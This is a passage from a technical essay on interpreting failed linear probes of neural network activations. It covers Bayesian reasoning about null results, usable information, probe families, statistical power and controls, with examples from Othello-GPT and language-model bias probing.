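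Levinstein and Herrmann's results support the first claim, that their truth probes failed on negated statements. The third claim would have been wrong for some other models, in which Bürger and colleagues found a truth direction that works for both affirmative and negated statements. Levy and Geva's failure to read whole numbers in base 2,000 supports the second claim, and they claimed no more than that. White and colleagues made a claim of the third kind when they concluded that BERT encodes part of syntax nonlinearly. Nobody has overturned it, but it comes from a few probes on a single layer.

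None of these disputes turned on a bad measurement. The risky step is the one from the second claim to the third.

### How far a null result should move an estimate

Let R be the hypothesis that the network has a linear representation of the state. After a probe fails, Bayes' rule gives

odds of R after the failure = odds of R before × P(failure if R) / P(failure if not R)

If the probe would almost certainly have succeeded had R been true, the fraction is close to zero and the null result is strong evidence against R. The fraction is one when the probe would have failed whether or not R was true, so in that case the null result is no evidence about R.

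The numbers in the following example are invented. A researcher gives R a probability of 60%. A probe trained on the variable that the network stores succeeds 95% of the time, and any other probe appears to succeed 2% of the time. If the researcher is certain of having the right target, a failure leaves

(0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.98) = 7%

Now suppose the researcher probes for colour and thinks a linear code, if there is one, has only a 30% chance of using colour. The probability of failure if R is true rises to 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.98, or about 70%, so a failed probe lowers the probability of R only from 60% to 52%.

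| Test (invented numbers) | Before | After every probe fails |
|---|---|---|
| The target is certainly right | 60% | 7% |
| Colour only, 30% likely to be right | 60% | 52% |
| Colour and ownership, 90% likely to include the right one | 60% | 18% |

The failed colour probe is still strong evidence against a linear code for colour, lowering its probability from 18% (30% of 60%) to about 1%. One experiment can therefore nearly settle the second claim while barely changing the probability of the third.

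The conclusion depends mainly on how likely the target is to be right, which is hard to judge in advance. In 2022 colour seemed the obvious way to describe a board. Someone who gave it a 90% chance of being the right target would have lowered their confidence that the representation existed from 60% to 18% after the failure. If that 90% was too high, training the colour probe on more games would not have corrected it.

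### Information that is present and information that a probe can use

Information theory offers little help to anyone trying to prove that something is absent. Pimentel and colleagues (2020) start from the data processing inequality. A network computes its activations h from the input x, so for any property y

I(h; y) ≤ I(x; y)

The two sides are equal if h determines x. Activations that depend on a whole sentence will usually differ between sentences, so in principle they contain all the information about a sentence's grammar that the sentence itself does. This can also be true of an untrained network. In this sense hardly any network lacks the information, so the fourth claim must be about what the network computes or uses.

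A probe's average cross-entropy loss, measured in bits, sets a lower bound on the information:

I(h; y) ≥ H(y) − loss

Here H(y) is the uncertainty about y before the activations h are known. The bound holds because no probe can have a lower expected loss than the uncertainty that remains once h is known. A loss well below H(y) therefore proves that h contains information about y, while a loss close to H(y) proves only that the amount of information is at least about zero. In the balanced Othello example, the best linear probe has a loss of one bit per disc, so the bound is zero, even though the activations completely determine each disc's colour.

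Xu and others (2020) proposed a definition under which failure does mean something. They choose a family of probes V and define the usable information as

I_V(h → y) = lowest loss in V without h − lowest loss in V with h

If V contains only linear probes, a fully trained linear probe that does no better than a constant guess shows that the usable information is zero. This makes the second claim measurable. Usable information can also increase in later layers, as it did when Alain and Bengio's probes improved with depth.

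The choice of target affects usable information far more than ordinary information. Relabelling an Othello board from colours to owners changes the ordinary information about the board by at most one bit. In the balanced example, it raises the information a linear probe can use from zero to one bit per disc, or 34 bits summed over the discs of an average board.

Both definitions contain y, so neither helps researchers choose it. Researchers have to define the property in advance and tend to pick one they already consider relevant, which Belinkov's review lists among the limits of probing.

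Researchers can at least compare types of probe instead of choosing one in advance. In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) score each pairing of a representation with a type of probe by its evidence, which is the probability that the pairing gives to the observed labels, averaged over the probe weights considered plausible beforehand. Very simple probes score badly because they cannot produce the labels, and very flexible ones because they could have produced almost any labels. On 28 language tasks, a linear probe was enough for random vectors, while BERT's vectors sometimes needed a nonlinear one. Immer and colleagues warn that using only linear probes can mislead. On Othello, their method would presumably have picked a nonlinear probe for colour, but it holds the labels fixed, so it could not have led researchers to try ownership as the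 target instead.

### Probe families that do not depend on coordinates

Two networks can behave identically and still store the same information along different axes. A probe that worked on one and failed on the other would reveal something about the axes, which are arbitrary. Lee and Kondor prove that if two networks give every input the same output scores through a linear final layer, then, under some technical conditions, their last hidden states differ only by an invertible linear map. Allowing for constants in the final layer adds a shift:

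h′ = Ah + b

Lee and Kondor therefore ask for families of probes that are stable under such changes, meaning that if one probe in the family can compute a score from h, another can compute the same score from h′. Linear probes with a constant term qualify because new weights and a new constant can compensate for A and b. Lee and Kondor also want the family to be shallow, which they define as being a finite-dimensional space of functions. Only polynomials up to some fixed degree meet both conditions, and linear probes are the case of degree 1. By contrast, a probe restricted to a few products of individual activations can succeed in one set of coordinates and fail in another.

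A linear probe's failure therefore doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, which strengthens the second claim. But changing the coordinates doesn't change the labels, so this stability doesn't rule out a mismatched target. The proof that equivalent networks differ by such a change of coordinates also covers only the final layer, while most of the reversals come from earlier layers.

The series of polynomials suggests a more useful description than "nonlinear". If a network stores ownership and the turn linearly, then colour is a product of two linear readings:

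c = (w·h + b₁)(u·h + b₂)

Colour then has degree 2 and ownership has degree 1. Lee and Kondor's degree-2 probes include products of this form. A probe of this kind trained on Othello colours should have the ownership direction and the turn direction as its two factors, and the turn factor should be the same for all 64 squares. A researcher could find the better target this way without first studying a neuron. None of the Othello studies reports trying it.

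### Calculating the power of a null result

Some probes fail for lack of data. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, work out when that is the likely explanation. They imagine an auditor who probes a language model for a demographic attribute such as gender. Only a fraction α of the texts mention it, and the rest are neutral and get random labels. The activations for the two marked groups form two clusters, with centres a distance s apart in units of the spread within each cluster. The highest AUROC that any linear probe can reach is then

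α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. AUROC compares one text from each group, and the three terms cover pairs in which both texts, one text or neither text mentions the attribute. If neither does, the comparison is a coin toss. When the clusters are far apart both Φ terms are close to 1, so with α = 0.3 the ceiling is 0.755.

Hai and Li tested the formula on six models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Qwen2.5-7B, and four attributes (gender, race, religion and age). For each attribute they wrote 680 marked sentences and 680 neutral ones. When every sentence was marked, linear probes scored 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. With 300 sentences, 30% of them marked, probes on the same models scored between 0.67 and 0.73. Given only the value of s measured on marked sentences, the formula predicted the scores at other values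 of α with a median error of 0.015.

If there is no signal, the AUROC on n held-out texts varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 1/√(3n). To have an 80% chance of detecting a signal at the 5% level, a probe's expected AUROC must exceed 0.5 by about 2.5 of these standard deviations. For well-separated clusters, that takes about 32 texts when 30% are marked and about 870 when 5% are. These figures assume the best possible probe, but on synthetic data, trained probes needed 2 to 2.5 times the marked fraction the theory gives.

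Hai and Li recommend reporting a null result below the threshold as "underpowered" rather than "unbiased". In their own experiments, they tested all 24 combinations at nine values of α, and 54 of the 216 tests came out null even though every model separated the fully marked sentences perfectly.

They also ran the whole procedure on pure noise. When they treated five repeated cross-validations of the same data as independent, 22% to 37% of the tests found a signal, instead of the intended 5%. Assuming a standard deviation 1.4 times as large lowered the rate to between 2% and 4%. The correction also makes null results harder to interpret, because a test needs about twice as much data to keep the same power.

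A power calculation assumes a value of s. For disc colour in the balanced Othello example, s is zero because black and white discs have the same average activation, so no sample is large enough. A researcher who assumed a typical value of s would have called the test extremely well powered. Nanda and colleagues trained their colour probe on up to 3.5 million games, and it still failed. A large sample supports the second claim but adds little to the third.

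Hai and Li's neutral sentences show how much a null result can depend on the labels. With random labels, classifiers trained on these sentences detected nothing in 72 tests. Hai and Li then labelled the sentences about professions by whether mostly men or mostly women do the job, and linear probes scored 1.000 in all six models. These sentences covered only 16 professions, but if a probe for explicit gender words had failed on them, that would not have shown that the activations contain nothing about gender.

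### A null that came from the instrument

Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, investigated whether the activations of Google's Gemma-4-31B represent the path it rejects when it chooses between two. Each prompt described a small graph as a list of rules. Two first moves, A and B, led down separate branches to rewards, and the model answered with one letter. Sion recorded the activations just before the answer and trained a probe to identify which of six named states was two steps down the rejected branch. The probe had to be right on both graphs of a related pair, which would happen by chance 2.8% of the time.

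The experiment had many safeguards. Sion excluded three other models that made only 55% to 61% of their choices correctly on the simplest graphs, where Gemma got all 60 right. Sion fixed the probe and the criterion in advance and opened the test data only once. The 293 usable pairs exceeded the required 180. The probe got 2.0% of them right, while a baseline given only seven features of the text and the model's choice got 19.5%.

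Sion then tested the probe on easier questions, using the development data. It could not even identify states on the chosen branch, although their names were printed in the prompt. Ordinary linear probes on the same activations predicted the model's choice with 97% to 100% accuracy. The original probe failed because it represented the candidates by the fixed, context-free input embeddings of their arbitrary names. Sion concluded that the null result was "a failure of the chosen measurement pipeline" and did not show that Gemma lacks any representation of the other path.

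Replacing the fixed embeddings with activations from the point where the model reads each name raised the score to 69% of pairs. This success was no more conclusive than the failure, because only two states lay two steps from the start, one on each branch. A decoder that found the chosen state and picked the other scored 82%.

Sion's third design used matched pairs of graphs. The chosen branch was the same in both, but two continuations on the rejected branch swapped places, so that a different one led to the reward. The activations for the candidate names were identical in both graphs. The probe's first result was 47.9%, and guessing would score 50%. But the probe scored 39.9% on a positive control, which was to identify a state on the chosen branch from twelve candidates. Sion had required 80% on this control and therefore classed the result as inconclusive.

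With more training data and a layer chosen by its score on the control, the probe scored 88.6% on the control, 75.6% on the continuation of the chosen branch, and 52.1% on that of the rejected branch (95% interval 48.0% to 55.7%). In other graphs, where the rules that differed came before the candidate names, it scored 70.3% on the rejected branch, so even this null result holds only for one order of the text.

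Sion recorded the outcome as "not detected" and decided against a final confirmatory test. If the true accuracy was two points above chance, a test with 600 new families of graphs would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting the difference. In the invented example above, a negative result from a test this weak would lower the probability that the representation exists from 60% to 50%.

### Checks that make a null informative

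Sion's positive control exposed a probe that could not read names, but the natural control for Othello, whether a square is occupied, would have missed the problem there. A linear probe reads occupancy easily but fails on colour, because colour changes sign with the turn and occupancy does not. A control is most useful when it shares whatever property of the target might make the probe fail. Passing a control also doesn't guarantee statistical power. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), which analyses physiological recordings, reports a null result with passing controls, but a later calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect.

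Training a separate probe in each context, as Nanda did for odd and even moves, directly tests for sign changes. Li's group could have done this in 2022 without having thought of ownership. For language models, researchers could split the data by negation, notation or the role the model is playing.

We can compare linear and nonlinear probes without guessing the context. On Othello-GPT, the nonlinear probe for colour far outperformed the linear one, but on a network with random weights it did hardly any better than the linear one. So the trained network had computed the board, and the linear colour probe missed it.

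Extending the invented example shows why this was a warning about the target. We divide the 60% for a linear code into 18% for colour and 42% for some other description. We split the remaining 40% between a purely nonlinear code and no code, 20% each. We also assume that a nonlinear probe succeeds 90% of the time if there is any code and 5% of the time if there is none.

| Hypothesis (invented numbers) | Before | Linear colour probe fails | Nonlinear probe also succeeds |
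|---|---|---|---|
| Linear code for colour | 18% | 1% | 1% |
| Linear code for another description | 42% | 51% | 66% |
| Nonlinear code only | 20% | 24% | 31% |
| No code | 20% | 24% | 2% |

Together, the two results raise the probability of some linear code from 60% to 67%. They rule out a linear code for colour and the absence of any code, but do not favour either of the two remaining hypotheses. Li's group read the gap as evidence for a nonlinear code, but it was equally compatible with a linear code for a variable they had not tried. Someone who starts with a stronger belief in nonlinear codes should still have one after seeing these results.

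When a nonlinear probe clearly beats a linear one, a shortage of data is an unlikely cause. In Hai and Li's model of two equally spread clusters with neutral texts midway between them, no nonlinear probe can beat the best linear one. On real activations, their small neural-network probe usually did slightly worse than the linear probe, and gained more than 0.005 AUROC in only 4 of 72 settings. They recommend nonlinear probes for diagnosis, since a clear advantage means the linear probe falls short of what the activations allow. The disc colours in Othello form an XOR pattern instead of two clusters, so the model's limit on nonlinear probes does not apply.

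Finding no gap between linear and nonlinear probes is weaker evidence. Zhu and colleagues found no clear advantage for a nonlinear probe on the logarithms of numbers, yet later probes recovered exact digits from the same kind of model. A nonlinear probe may also need more examples than the researcher has.

Finally, the conclusion should name the target, along with the model, layer and data. For example, "Linear probes for black and white fail on Othello-GPT at every layer" was true in 2022 and is still true, and readers could have seen from it which variable to change.

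### Whether the linear hypothesis can still fail

If researchers can blame every null result on the choice of target, no experiment counts against the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues point out in their survey that whenever a feature turns out to be nonlinear, a defender can reply that the hypothesis doesn't cover that feature. They also find that formal statistical tests don't settle the matter. Such a test might reject the idea that a model's embeddings follow a normal distribution, but that would be little evidence about whether they are organised into linear directions.

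The objection is fair against anyone who says only that the target may have been wrong. If they can name no alternative, they have given no reason to discount the null result beyond the general chance that one exists. Nanda's explanation was better because he named the variable and tested it on the same network, where the explanation could have failed.

Claims about a single variable remain easy to refute. A claim about a whole state can be made refutable by fixing Y, the set of allowed targets, in advance. One possible rule allows the original variable and its product with any one context variable that a linear probe can already read. With ten such context variables, each with two values, Y has eleven members. If a nonlinear probe succeeded and all eleven linear probes failed at every layer, with adequate power and passing controls, that would be substantial evidence against a linear code.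 Trying many targets also risks false positives. On pure noise, Hai and Li's uncorrected test found at least one signal in 83% to 95% of batches of 24.

Interventions could also count against the hypothesis. In Othello-GPT, adding a fixed vector flips a disc about as reliably as a gradient edit through a nonlinear probe. If the gradient edit had worked but fixed vectors had failed for every target in Y, a nonlinear code would have been the better explanation.

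To assess the broader hypothesis that networks tend to store things linearly, we need to know how often a gap between linear and nonlinear probes disappears once researchers search seriously for another target. Nobody has a reliable figure, because the known cases are few and a search that finds a better target is probably easier to publish than one that finds nothing.

The hypothesis would also be easier to test if it predicted where linear codes should be missing. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 study of the language models GPT-J and OLMo 7B, in which Merullo and others found a linear map from a country's activations to its capital's, but none from a company's to its chief executive's. How often the paired names appeared together in the training data predicted which relations would be linear. Anyone who attributes the failure on chief executives to a wrong target would have to explain why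 that failure depends on frequency.

Some encodings may stay nonlinear under any sensible relabelling, and the recurrent network that stores token position in concentric layers is a candidate.
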